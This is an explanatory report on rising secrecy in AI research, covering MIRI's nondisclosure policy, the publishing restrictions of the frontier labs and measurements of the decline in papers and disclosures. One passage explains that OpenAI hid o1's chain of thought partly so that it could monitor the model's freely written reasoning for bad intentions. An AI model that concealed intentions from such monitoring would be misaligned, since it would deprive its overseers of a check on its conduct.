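In its review of 2018, MIRI said progress on the new research was "steady and significant" but significantly slower than it would have liked, partly because of the usual difficulties of software development. The review also compared Scott Garrabrant's predictions of how much progress each area would make that year with his later scores for the published work. Garrabrant led MIRI's older and more mathematical research. On his scale, 1 meant limited progress, 2 weak to modest and 3 modest.

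| Area | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| Embedded world-models: how an agent can model a world that contains it | 3 | 1 |
| Robust delegation: how an agent can hand its goals to another, more capable one | 2 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment: how to keep a system's parts from working against each other | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

The published work fell short of the predictions in three areas and exceeded them in none. But MIRI warned against judging its overall progress by the scores, because more of the year's research had stayed private than Garrabrant had expected. MIRI decided not to register predictions for 2019 because it could not tell how much it would disclose, so outsiders lost one of their few ways to compare its results with its expectations.

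At the end of 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" on the new research but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later Soares reported that the project had "largely failed". He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Some staff left, some tried to rescue parts of the project, and others moved to different experiments. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) described the outcome more mildly, as less concrete progress than expected.

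The project's failure doesn't prove that secrecy slowed the work, because it might have gone even more slowly in public. The project was also unlikely to succeed, since MIRI was looking for a new foundation for a technology the rest of the field had already settled on. Soares could not say whether MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory was to blame, and he did not mention secrecy. But he said MIRI lost hope partly because the work was moving too slowly, so any speed-up from the policy was too small for MIRI's purposes.

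If the theory was at fault, outside critics might have found the flaw sooner. Readers offered criticism as soon as they saw the announcement, in the comments under Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a LessWrong forum post linking to it. Charlie Steiner doubted that any alternative to neural networks could keep a program that classifies pictures of cats from being very complicated. John Maxwell thought MIRI was confusing itself by using "optimization" both for finding the highest or lowest value of a function and for an agent changing the world to suit its preferences. These objections may have been wrong or already familiar to MIRI, but both commenters had only a general description to work from and could not say whether the actual research had these problems.

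By 2024 MIRI was prioritizing policy and public communication over research. It thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make enough progress in time, and hoped governments would agree to halt the development of AI smarter than people. In 2018 MIRI didn't need to explain much because it was leaving persuasion to others, but persuasion had since become its main work.

### The predicted costs

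MIRI expected secrecy to have "substantial" drawbacks. It thought it would have more trouble attracting and assessing new researchers, get less feedback from outsiders and help their research less. It also expected that donors would find its work harder to judge and that keeping secrets would itself be a burden. It planned to work hard to offset the harm to hiring and was not very worried about helping outsiders less, but it expected to bear most of the other drawbacks in full.

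Hiring fell behind plan. MIRI had aimed to add ten research staff by the end of 2019, but in its review of 2018 it reported three hires so far and thought six to eight was the most likely total. The policy can't explain much of this shortfall, because most of the period came before MIRI announced it. MIRI was also spending heavily on recruitment, and in 2018 it ran eight workshops for computer scientists and hosted nine research interns.

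MIRI expected trouble with donors, but its income shows no sign of it. Donations fell by 12% in 2018, to just over $5.1 million, and the number of new donors fell by 27%, but the policy only became public in late November of that year. MIRI attributed the fall in donations to an unusual 2017, when supporters gave large amounts of cryptocurrency at the top of the market. By late December 2020 it had received at least $6.4 million for the year, and a summary on LessWrong, *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy*, called its funding situation good. Its spending had roughly doubled in two years, from $3.75 million to just over $7.4 million.

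The sources of the money had changed, however. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation, provided a little over a quarter of MIRI's donations in 2018 and about two-thirds in 2020. Secrecy may have discouraged small donors, who depend on published work, more than a foundation that can ask questions in private. But part of the shift may have occurred because MIRI held no formal fundraiser in the winter of 2020, whereas its annual fundraiser had brought in $951,000 in 2018.

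### What outsiders could not judge

Outsiders can follow MIRI's spending, hiring and published papers. But MIRI called its public work "unrepresentative" of its research as a whole, and most of its other research programs were also closed by default. Outsiders therefore have to rely on MIRI's own verdict on the quality of the hidden work. That verdict deserves some trust, because an organisation that depends on donations has little to gain by announcing that its main project has failed.

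There is no comparable evidence about whether the work was dangerous. In 2018 MIRI had said that its current insights "just aren't that practically useful" and that its new algorithms would not be sorting cat pictures any time soon, which gave sceptics a reason to doubt that they needed protecting. MIRI answered that others might build something dangerous on an insight years later. That argument is coherent, but it would justify withholding almost any basic research, and nobody can test it without seeing the work. When Soares reported the failure in 2020, he described the project in a sentence and gave no technical details, so outsiders still could not judge whether it would have helped anybody build more capable AI.

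Donors also had difficulty telling whether MIRI was protecting dangerous discoveries or had discovered nothing. One questioner later asked MIRI for a list of its outputs and budgets, with at least the hours worked on any project too dangerous to describe. Duncan Sabien, who worked for MIRI, replied that it had closed its research by default for fear of speeding up AI, but didn't publish exhaustive lists for a different reason. MIRI wanted to try many unusual projects without having to justify each one, and looked for donors who would accept that.

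Other researchers worried about the policy's effect on the field. Ben Pace, commenting on Bensinger's post, called it a very bad strategy for building up alignment research, though a sensible one for an organisation concerned only with its own progress. Another commenter, TurnTrout, was planning a dissertation on related problems and expected to be frustrated if he duplicated insights MIRI already had. Soares had conceded in the announcement that the policy would hurt collaboration with such researchers, and had invited them to get in touch or consider joining MIRI.

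Donald Hobson raised the case of students who might join MIRI in five years and would want to learn from its work in the meantime. He suggested that MIRI put even rough notes online once it was confident they were safe. Soares had already said that people were getting little from his "current ramblings", because he kept meeting readers of MIRI's papers who deeply misunderstood the motives behind them. But Hobson's students were a different audience, since they would be reading to learn how MIRI thought.

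The effect on MIRI's staff is harder to establish. Those who left in 2020 presumably had less published work to show other employers. MIRI expected secrecy to cause social problems, but weighed these against the relief of thinking without an audience. David Manheim, who knew a similar problem from biosecurity, agreed that having to keep one's thoughts separate from one's conversation "imposes a real cost". Under MIRI's policy, staff could talk freely with colleagues, but not with friends and collaborators elsewhere.

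### Conjecture's narrower rule

Conjecture, an AI safety company, adopted a formal secrecy policy in 2022 and described it in *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). Yudkowsky and others commented on a draft of the document. An infohazard, or information hazard, is a risk of harm from spreading true information. Conjecture applied the term only to information that could speed up the development of AGI, and explicitly excluded information that was merely bad for its reputation. It kept secret only projects that could conceivably make AI more capable, whereas MIRI had kept most of its research secret by default. Anthropic decided on each release separately and formally reviewed difficult cases.

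Conjecture's staff had to classify each project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project, while staff could discuss a private one with particular groups, such as another safety organisation. A private project could become public only if everyone working on it and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agreed. Anyone who deliberately leaked information, including the company's leaders, would lose their job.

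The company kept secrets even from most of its own staff, and gave a calculation to explain why. If each of $n$ people keeps all the company's secrets with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that nobody leaks is

$$p^n.$$

If thirty people are each independently 99% reliable, the chance that all of them are reliable is 74%. It falls to 21% if each is 95% reliable and 4% if each is 90% reliable. But one purpose of secrecy at MIRI had been to let researchers share ideas more freely with each other.

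Concern about danger explains Conjecture's rule better than MIRI's, because Conjecture's rule covered only work that might be hazardous and was not justified by saving time or by the low value of unfinished ideas. Conjecture promised to discuss the policy with its whole staff every quarter, but set no measure of whether it was working. Outsiders could not count the projects it affected, because the policy aimed to hide the number of secret projects from anyone who did not need to know it.

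## What did the frontier labs stop publishing, and what reasons did they give?

MIRI's secrecy made little difference to most AI researchers, who had never used its theories. They relied much more on work published by the large laboratories, three of which restricted their publishing or disclosed an existing restriction in February and March 2023. Google's head of AI told his staff to hold papers back until the company had used the results in products. On 8 March, Anthropic explained that it generally did not publish work on making models more capable. Six days later, OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 and declined to explain how the model was built.

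All of this happened within four months of ChatGPT's launch, but the labs gave different reasons. In published documents, OpenAI cited both competition and safety, and Anthropic cited safety. Google's staff were told the reason was competition. Most of what outsiders know about Google's rules comes from employees who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### OpenAI's papers on GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), came out two years after the Charter and was still nearly as detailed as the Transformer paper. The researchers trained eight models of different sizes and reported each one's layer count, layer width, number of attention heads and learning rate. The largest, GPT-3 itself, had 96 layers and 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers also reported that they trained it on V100 graphics processors in a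 cluster that Microsoft provided.

The researchers were almost as specific about the data. They trained each model on 300 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. About 60% of this text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which they had filtered from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. A collection of linked web pages supplied 22%, two collections of books 16% and Wikipedia 3%. Training went through the Wikipedia text 3.4 times but covered less than half of the Common Crawl text. The researchers admitted that a bug had left some test questions in the training data and that they could not afford to train the model again.

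With these figures an outsider could estimate the cost of catching up. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so GPT-3 needed roughly

$$6\times(175\times10^{9})\times(300\times10^{9})\approx 3\times10^{23}$$

operations, which a competitor could turn into a budget. The paper was not completely open, however. The researchers called the book collections Books1 and Books2 and described them only as "internet-based", so a reader could not tell which books they contained.

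OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the corresponding description in three sentences. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 was a Transformer trained to predict the next token, using public and licensed data, and then adjusted using human feedback. It gave no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. Readers can't repeat the calculation for GPT-4 because the report omits both of the numbers it requires.

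OpenAI explained this briefly, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It did not say how much each reason mattered, or which of the withheld details would be dangerous to publish. It planned to share more details with third parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency.

OpenAI still published a great deal about what GPT-4 could do. The model scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, compared with around the bottom 10% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5, but it ranked in the bottom 5% on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. OpenAI also published a long system card describing the model's risks and safeguards, and released the software it used to run its tests. It admitted, as it had for GPT-3, that some test material was in the training data.

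The most technical part of the report concerns prediction. OpenAI trained much smaller models by the same methods and measured the loss of each, a number that is lower the better a model predicts text. It then fitted the curve

$$L(C)=aC^{b}+c,$$

where $L$ is the loss, $C$ is the computing used in training and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants. Using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. Rivals learned from this that such forecasts are possible, which is valuable to anyone about to spend a fortune on one training run. But OpenAI plotted computing as a fraction of GPT-4's own, so its chart has no absolute scale, and it did not explain the engineering that had made its models so predictable.

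With GPT-4, OpenAI crossed the closed-flagships threshold, since nobody could have repeated the work from the report.

### How Sutskever ranked the two reasons

The day after the launch, Ilya Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended the decision in an interview with The Verge. Vincent reported in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research* that Sutskever called both reasons, competition and safety, self-evident, but said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to develop, he said, and many other companies wanted to do the same thing. He expected safety to become a more salient reason as models grew more powerful, because at some point it would be quite easy to do a great deal of harm with them.

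In his January 2016 email, Sutskever gave only safety as a reason for becoming less open. When OpenAI closed its leading model, he put competition first and said the serious danger was still to come. The danger he described had also changed, from someone building AI carelessly to people using the models to cause harm on purpose.

Vincent also asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research. "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong," Sutskever replied. He argued that open-sourcing makes no sense if AGI will be extremely powerful, and expected this to be obvious to everyone within a few years. He described the change as the correction of a mistake, but his 2016 email had already treated openness as temporary, which suggests that OpenAI was following an old plan.

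Some observers suspected a legal motive for withholding training data. Developers collect training text from the web, much of it probably under copyright, and artists and the photo agency Getty Images were already suing makers of image generators. Sutskever answered that training data is technology and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data.

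The critics also made safety arguments. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI said people needed to know what data a model had learned from to judge where it would fail, and compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car that might have been trained without any data on snow. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, accepted that a company had every right to keep its methods secret, but asked how outside researchers could then suggest fixes. Sutskever agreed that more would be learned about the models if more people could study them, and OpenAI had given some academic institutions access for this purpose. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons were good but did not want individual companies making such decisions.

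### Hiding o1's reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. The blog post announcing it, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reported results such as a place among the top 500 US students on a qualifying exam for the Mathematical Olympiad. The post described the training as a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm, in which the model learns by trial and reward, and called the process highly data-efficient.

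OpenAI also decided to hide the model's working, known as its chain of thought, and show users only a summary that the model wrote. The company's reasons, quoted in Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, were user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought.

OpenAI hoped to monitor the model for bad intentions by reading what it wrote to itself. This works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI could not train it to keep that writing polite or within the rules. OpenAI did not want users to see the unfiltered text. That is a reason to hide it from ordinary chat users, but it does not by itself explain why outside researchers should not read it.

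Willison, a software developer who disliked the decision, took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies to train their models on o1's reasoning. A rival with thousands of worked solutions could use them to teach its own model to reason in the same way. OpenAI had already withheld its method in the GPT-4 report, and with o1 it also withheld text that the model produced, partly because that text could partially substitute for a method.

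Four months later, at the end of January 2025, Altman was more apologetic. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just shaken the industry, and he was asked in a Reddit question-and-answer session whether OpenAI would consider publishing its research. He favoured the idea. He said the company was "on the wrong side of history" on openness about how its technology works, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). Less than two years earlier, Sutskever had predicted that everyone would soon see why open-sourcing AI was unwise. Altman's remark was not a policy, but it shows that OpenAI's leaders did not agree on whether the company had been right to become less open.

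### Google's rule of products before papers

In May 2023, the Washington Post article *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* revealed that Google had restricted publication of its AI research. Jeff Dean, Google's longtime head of AI, had run his department much like a university, and it had published nearly 500 papers since 2019. At a meeting that February, according to two people with knowledge of it, Dean told the research division that they could now share their work only after Google had turned it into products. He justified the change by saying that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers.

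Patents had not helped Google much with the Transformer. The company patented parts of the design, but Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, told Celina Zhao of the journal Science that he doubted anybody was paying for it. Zhao's 2026 report appears in Roughly Daily's *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations*. A company that can't charge for an idea once it is public can still profit by keeping the idea to itself for a while.

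The publishing rules for Google's language model researchers had been getting stricter since December 2022, when executives declared a "Code Red" over ChatGPT. One former researcher told the Washington Post that a paper could need repeated, intense reviews with senior staff. Some researchers worried that someone else would publish the same discovery while they waited. Others thought managers might use the extra approvals to quietly bury controversial work, and mentioned a 2020 paper on the harms of large language models by the leaders of Google's Ethical AI team.

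Many employees nevertheless welcomed Dean's announcement with cheerful emoji on the live stream. "OpenAI was beating us at our own game," one said. Brian Kihoon Lee, a researcher whom Google had laid off that January, explained in an April blog post that publishing helps the whole field grow, but that a company facing fierce competition also has to consider how much its rivals gain.

Google did not confirm any of this. Its spokesman called responsible AI a top priority and described the company's review process for AI products, in use since 2018, but did not address publishing papers. That spring Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned on television that AI could do a lot of harm to society, but the people who described the February meeting did not report that Dean had given danger as a reason.

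### DeepMind's embargo

In January 2023, Demis Hassabis suggested to Time that open publishing might soon have to end. By May, Google had merged Dean's Google Brain with DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge. Two years later, the Financial Times reported how far his laboratory had moved away from open publishing.

The newspaper's April 2025 article relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They described a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, according to Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026). Researchers also needed several approvals before publishing, and the purpose was to stop competitors from benefiting.

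DeepMind staff said that managers had blocked some papers. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* mentions papers with sensitive information about Google's Gemini models, comparisons in which Gemini did badly, and papers revealing vulnerabilities in other companies' systems. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the blocked work included research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

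Keeping Gemini's methods from rivals is ordinary trade secrecy. Suppressing an unfavourable comparison protects only Gemini's reputation, because the comparison contains no secret a rival could use. Staff said DeepMind held back a paper about a flaw in another company's model because it did not want to seem "hostile". They did not cite the danger that could come from publishing before that company had repaired the flaw. If they were right, DeepMind held back security research to protect its relations with a competitor.

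DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. Investing.com's *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) paraphrases the company as balancing this commitment with "strategic and competitive interests". If the paraphrase is accurate, this is the closest Google has come to officially giving a commercial reason. The unnamed scientists may have had grievances, and one called being unable to publish a career killer. But seven people described the restrictions, and DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed.

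Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that she could hardly imagine DeepMind releasing another AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, under such rules. She probably read too much into the embargo, which reportedly covered generative AI and not biology. But DeepMind has since moved most of the AlphaFold paper's authors to other work, including Gemini, so it may produce less research of that kind whatever its publishing rules.

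Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reported that lawmakers objected in August 2025 to Google's delay in releasing safety information for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. They called the document "minimal" and said it gave no substantive detail about outside testing. DeepMind answered that it was keeping its public commitments and that the British government's AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested the model.

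DeepMind's stricter publishing rules may have led some researchers to leave. The data company Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. It found that in the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve such people for every one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. Zeki's founder told Nolan that the change coincided with the stricter rules.

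Where the leavers went makes it doubtful that this was the main cause. Over the previous year, 25% of them had gone to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, neither of which publishes the methods behind its best models. Current and former staff mentioned large cash offers, low morale and the chance to own shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Some who left to found start-ups may have wanted more freedom to do research, but these figures give little support to the old expectation that researchers would leave a secretive lab for an open one.

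### Anthropic's rule for capabilities research

Anthropic's founders included members of the team that trained GPT-3 and described it in detail. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divided the company's research into three categories. Capabilities research makes models better at tasks in general, for example by making them more efficient. "Alignment capabilities" research covers ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science" covers whether such training has really worked.

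Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress. It worried that rapid progress might set off races in which companies or countries released untrustworthy AI systems, and did not claim that a criminal could do harm with a more efficient training method. The concern about races is close to Bostrom's reasoning, and the policy follows the pattern that OpenAI's Charter had implied.

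The company had also delayed releasing Claude, its main model. It trained the first version in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research. By March 2023 it had begun to release Claude because, it said, the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. Hassabis had similarly defended publishing the Chinchilla paper by saying that others already knew the result. But rivals can match Claude's performance without knowing how Anthropic achieved it, so this argument for releasing Claude doesn't extend to publishing the methods behind it.

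The categories overlap. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgments of its answers, makes the model both better behaved and easier to sell. Anthropic acknowledged that people debated whether this "really" was safety research, and concluded that it was. Its rule therefore allowed it to publish some methods that were worth money to a competitor.

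The competitive reason that Albergotti reported eleven months later, in February 2024, sounds different, but he paraphrased the company without quoting anyone on this point and may have simplified a longer answer. Both reasons could also be true, since either would be a reason to withhold the same papers.

In the same article, Jack Clark, who had spoken for OpenAI about its Charter in 2018 and was by then a co-founder of Anthropic, said on the record that he wanted the government to pay for computing that academics could use. Without it, he said, a very small group of organisations would be left with "a bunch of insights that are hard to publish", though he did not explain why they would be hard to publish.

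### Meta as the exception

Albergotti found that employees at the top AI companies had to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, stop publishing papers. When he asked the head of one major company, whom he did not name, whether it planned to publish its discoveries, the man "looked at me like I was crazy". Daniel Zhang of Stanford University told him that large technology companies still published many papers, but these were less likely to reveal how the most advanced models worked.

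Meta was the one exception he named. It published its research and let almost anyone use Llama, its family of language models, under partly open terms. An early version of Llama had leaked online a few weeks before GPT-4 launched and started an argument about whether open research was too risky, but Meta was still releasing its models a year later. It changed course in April 2026 with Muse Spark, a closed model.

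By the summer of 2026, Chinese companies were among the main supporters of openness. Zhao reports that leading American laboratories increasingly kept the details of their best models secret, while Chinese laboratories such as Moonshot AI were more open. Moonshot had just put the weights of its Kimi K3 model online.

The table lists the American restrictions of 2023 to 2025, the reason given for each at the time, and who gave it.

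| Lab | Date | Layer closed | Stated reason | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | February 2023 | Existence of papers, until a product uses the work | OpenAI kept up by reading Google's papers | Dean, according to two unnamed people |
| Anthropic | March 2023, when it stated the policy | Existence and method of capabilities research | Publishing would speed up progress in capabilities | The company, officially |
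| OpenAI | March 2023, GPT-4 | Method | Competition and safety; Sutskever ranked competition higher | The company and its chief scientist, officially |
| Anthropic | February 2024, same practice | Existence and method of capabilities research | Competition | The company, as Albergotti paraphrased it |
| OpenAI | September 2024, o1 | Results the model produces: its raw reasoning | User experience, competitive advantage and monitoring | The company, officially |
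| Google DeepMind | Reported April 2025 | Existence of papers, for six months or indefinitely | Keeping rivals from benefiting, protecting Gemini's image and not seeming hostile | Current and former staff, unnamed |

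## How large is the decline when it is counted?

Some measures of open publication have fallen and others have risen, so no single percentage describes the decline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now disclose much less about how they build their largest models than OpenAI did for GPT-3. The number of papers from the biggest companies also seems to have fallen between 2023 and 2024, though the size of the drop is uncertain, and the counts for several universities fell over the same period. The main AI conferences published about ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014, and researchers publishing there shared code and data far more often.

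None of the available counts includes results that AI models produce, such as proofs or newly found software flaws, so the figures below would stay the same even if a lab withheld many of them.

### Papers from the largest companies

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) made the most direct count in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and compared five companies with six American universities. They found most of the papers by searching titles and abstracts in OpenAlex, a free research database, for terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so they took those from Anthropic's website. They also added papers from OpenAI's site.

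They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' employers. If $k$ of a paper's $n$ authors work for a company, the company gets

$$\frac{k}{n}$$

of the paper and the same fraction of its citations. Two OpenAI authors out of four earn OpenAI half a paper. The table gives the totals after this adjustment, with all of Google's research included under Google DeepMind.

| Institution | Citations per paper | Papers | Citations |
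|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 278 | 64 | 17,709 |
| Meta | 196 | 64 | 12,584 |
| Anthropic | 131 | 62 | 8,127 |
| Google DeepMind | 72 | 969 | 69,453 |
| Microsoft | 32 | 369 | 11,973 |
| Six universities together | 22 | 3,578 | 78,858 |

Google DeepMind wrote 63% of the companies' papers in these five years. OpenAI and Anthropic together wrote 8%, though those papers received 22% of the companies' citations. A fall in the companies' total is therefore mostly a fall at Google, and OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 hardly affects it. The GPT-4 report, which omits the method, also counts the same as the far fuller paper on GPT-3, so a lab can stop publishing its methods completely without changing the total.

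Strauss and colleagues found "some evidence of a broad-based decline" in papers between 2023 and 2024. Leaving aside Meta, whose website they did not search, Google DeepMind had the largest fall in both number and proportion. The number of papers from Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also fell noticeably. Their chart of yearly numbers uses a different scale for each institution, so readers can't compare the falls by the steepness of the lines.

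Secrecy is a poor explanation for the fall at the universities, because they had no chatbots to protect from rivals. Their researchers are also unlikely to have lost interest in language models in 2024. The database may have been missing some of that year's papers, or newer papers may have used terms that the search did not include. If so, part of Google DeepMind's fall is also an artefact of the data.

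One way to correct for this is to use the universities as a yardstick. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the database shows a fall of 20% at the universities and 50% at a company. If the universities really published as much as before, the database has recorded only 80% of the year's papers. The company's true output is then

$$\frac{0.50}{0.80}=0.625$$

of its earlier level, so it fell by 37.5% and not by 50%. The correction assumes that the database misses company papers and university papers equally often. That is more plausible for Google DeepMind than for OpenAI and Anthropic, since much of their work came from their own websites.

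Strauss and colleagues suggest two reasons for the fall in Google DeepMind's published papers. One, for which they cite the Financial Times, is that it may have deliberately published less in order to compete. The other is its change from a pure research laboratory into the developer of Gemini. Product work would reduce the number of papers even if managers approved every one, because people building a product have less time to do research and write it up. Nobody can tell from a count whether a missing paper was written but not published, or never written.

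Annual counts are also bad at detecting delay. If a lab finishes 100 papers a year, at an even pace, and starts holding 40 of them back for six months, as DeepMind reportedly does with some of its papers on generative AI, 20 papers slip into the next year and the first year's count drops to 80. In the second year, those 20 late papers replace another 20 that slip, so the count returns to 100 and stays there. The papers held back still appear six months late, and rivals have six months less to use them. Prompt release is part of open publishing, but the annual count drops only in the first year of the delays.

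The citation figures are less reliable than the paper counts. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data omitted OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised OpenAI's citation total by 73%.

### More papers, but fewer per researcher

A lab can publish more papers every year while leaving a growing share of its research unpublished.

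| | Year 1 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 | 1,000 |
| Papers published | 80 | 200 |
| Papers per researcher | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The lab publishes two and a half times as many papers in year 5 as in year 1, but only a quarter as many per researcher. If every researcher produces one result worth a paper each year, the lab withheld 20 results in year 1 and 800 in year 5. Someone who counted only papers would think the lab had become more open.

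The conclusion depends on who counts as a researcher. If only 250 of the 1,000 people in year 5 do work that could become a paper, and the other 750 turn results into products, the rate is still

$$\frac{200}{250}=0.8,$$

and the lab is as open as it ever was. To apply this to a real company, an outsider would need to know how many people did publishable research there in each year. Total staff is a poor substitute, because it includes everyone from lawyers to salespeople.

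### Start-ups worth more than a billion dollars

Only eight OpenAI researchers had written five or more papers, according to *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, a preprint that Stanford professor John Ioannidis and two colleagues released on 15 July 2026, before peer review. Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* compared that figure with OpenAI's staff of about 4,500. A "unicorn" is a start-up worth more than $1 billion.

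In 2016 Ioannidis had already criticised Theranos for what he called "stealth research". The company claimed to diagnose hundreds of diseases from a drop of blood but had no peer-reviewed papers to support its technology, and it turned out to be a fraud. He and his colleagues have a similar worry about AI, particularly in medicine, where doctors might adopt tools that nobody outside the company that made them has checked.

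A study of 317 AI companies from 1998 to 2025 found that 166 of them, or 52.4%, had never led a research paper. Sixteen companies produced 59.9% of the papers and received 92% of the citations. OpenAI had 39.4% of the citations, followed by Megvii, a Chinese facial-recognition company, with 26.6%. Herald Business reports that these companies led 950 of the 919,486 AI papers produced worldwide in 2025, about 0.1%.

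The study determines whether a company "led" a paper from its first and last authors, who by custom are the person who did most of the work and the head of the research group. If a paper has ten authors, with a student first, a professor last and eight start-up employees in between, the start-up gets no credit in this study but would get 0.8 of a paper under the method of Strauss and colleagues. If the start-up's employees were first and last and the other eight authors worked at a university, the start-up would get a whole paper in this study and 0.2 under the other method.

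Such mixed papers are probably common, since 38% of the 1,988 company authors also had a post at a university or research institute. A rule about leadership is reasonable for identifying companies that do their own research, but it is less suitable for measuring openness, because a company that contributes eight authors to a public paper has shared its work whoever is listed first.

The study also covers only the scientific literature, so it leaves out company blogs and technical reports, where frontier labs publish much of their research. Strauss and colleagues included Anthropic's website in their count and found that Anthropic had 46% as many citations as OpenAI. OpenAI has 39.4% of all citations in the start-up study, so Anthropic would have about 18% if the same ratio held there. But third place went to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with 6.9%. The comparison is rough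 because the two studies cover different years and subjects, but the start-up study has probably missed most of Anthropic's published research. Other people use that research, as Anthropic's papers had about six times as many citations each as the universities' papers.

Leaving out technical reports matters less when measuring how much is published about methods. OpenAI's blog post on its o1 model is public but hardly explains how to build the model, so a study that ignores it loses little information about methods. Leaving out a report that described its method in full would be a serious error.

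The preprint acknowledges some of these gaps. *기업가치 10억달러 넘는 AI 기업 52.4%는 논문이 0편* (장, 2026), the Korean version of the Herald Business report, adds that the count could not include research whose authors did not state their employer, or material that circulated only inside a company. It also describes the 950 papers as work the companies were involved in, not work they led. If that is correct, the companies led fewer than 950.

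The study has two larger weaknesses as evidence of a decline. It covers start-ups, so it excludes Google, Microsoft and Meta, which wrote 92% of the company papers in the count by Strauss and colleagues. It also has no figure from an earlier year to compare with its headline number. Many of the 166 companies may sell products built on other people's models and may never have done research worth publishing, in which case they haven't stopped publishing.

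The study suggests that investors don't punish secrecy. The correlation between a company's value and its number of papers was 0.017, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one, so the number of papers accounts for about 0.03% (0.017 squared) of the differences in value. The study concludes that investors hardly look at a company's research record and rely on private information or other criteria. But the people who expected in 2016 that secrecy would hurt companies were thinking of recruitment, which the correlation doesn't measure.

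### What companies disclose about their largest models

The AI Index is an annual survey of the field by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Its chapter *Research and Development* (2026) reports that the most capable models are now the least transparent. For several of the models that took the most resources to train, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the developers no longer disclose the training code, number of parameters, dataset size or training time.

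This is the best evidence on the publication of methods, because an outsider would need these details to repeat the work. OpenAI had published two of them, the number of parameters and the amount of training data, for GPT-3 in 2020. Universities can't easily make up for the loss by training comparable models in public, since companies produced over 90% of the notable models of 2025.

Secrecy has also made the field harder to measure. In the AI Index, the largest reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but the frontier labs stopped reporting theirs during that time. The figures therefore cover only the companies that still report, and they would look the same if other labs had trained much larger models.

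Outsiders can still estimate how much computing was used in training without the developer's help, and Stanford HAI reports that the amount has continued to rise. But such an estimate recovers only part of what a full paper would have contained. Suppose a new model took an estimated $6\times10^{25}$ operations to train. By the rule of thumb that applied to GPT-3, its number of parameters multiplied by its number of training tokens is about $10^{25}$. That fits a model with one trillion parameters and ten trillion tokens, but also one with half a trillion parameters and twenty trillion tokens. A competitor would learn roughly what the training cost, but not how the developer divided it between a larger model and more data. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper was about that division and shows how valuable the missing information can be.

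The same institute had already reported a wider fall in disclosure. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (December 2025) presented a study that found that the industry was withholding key information. Such findings should be combined cautiously with counts of papers, because a company can publish dozens of papers a year on side projects and disclose nothing about how it built its main model.

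### Models that anyone can download

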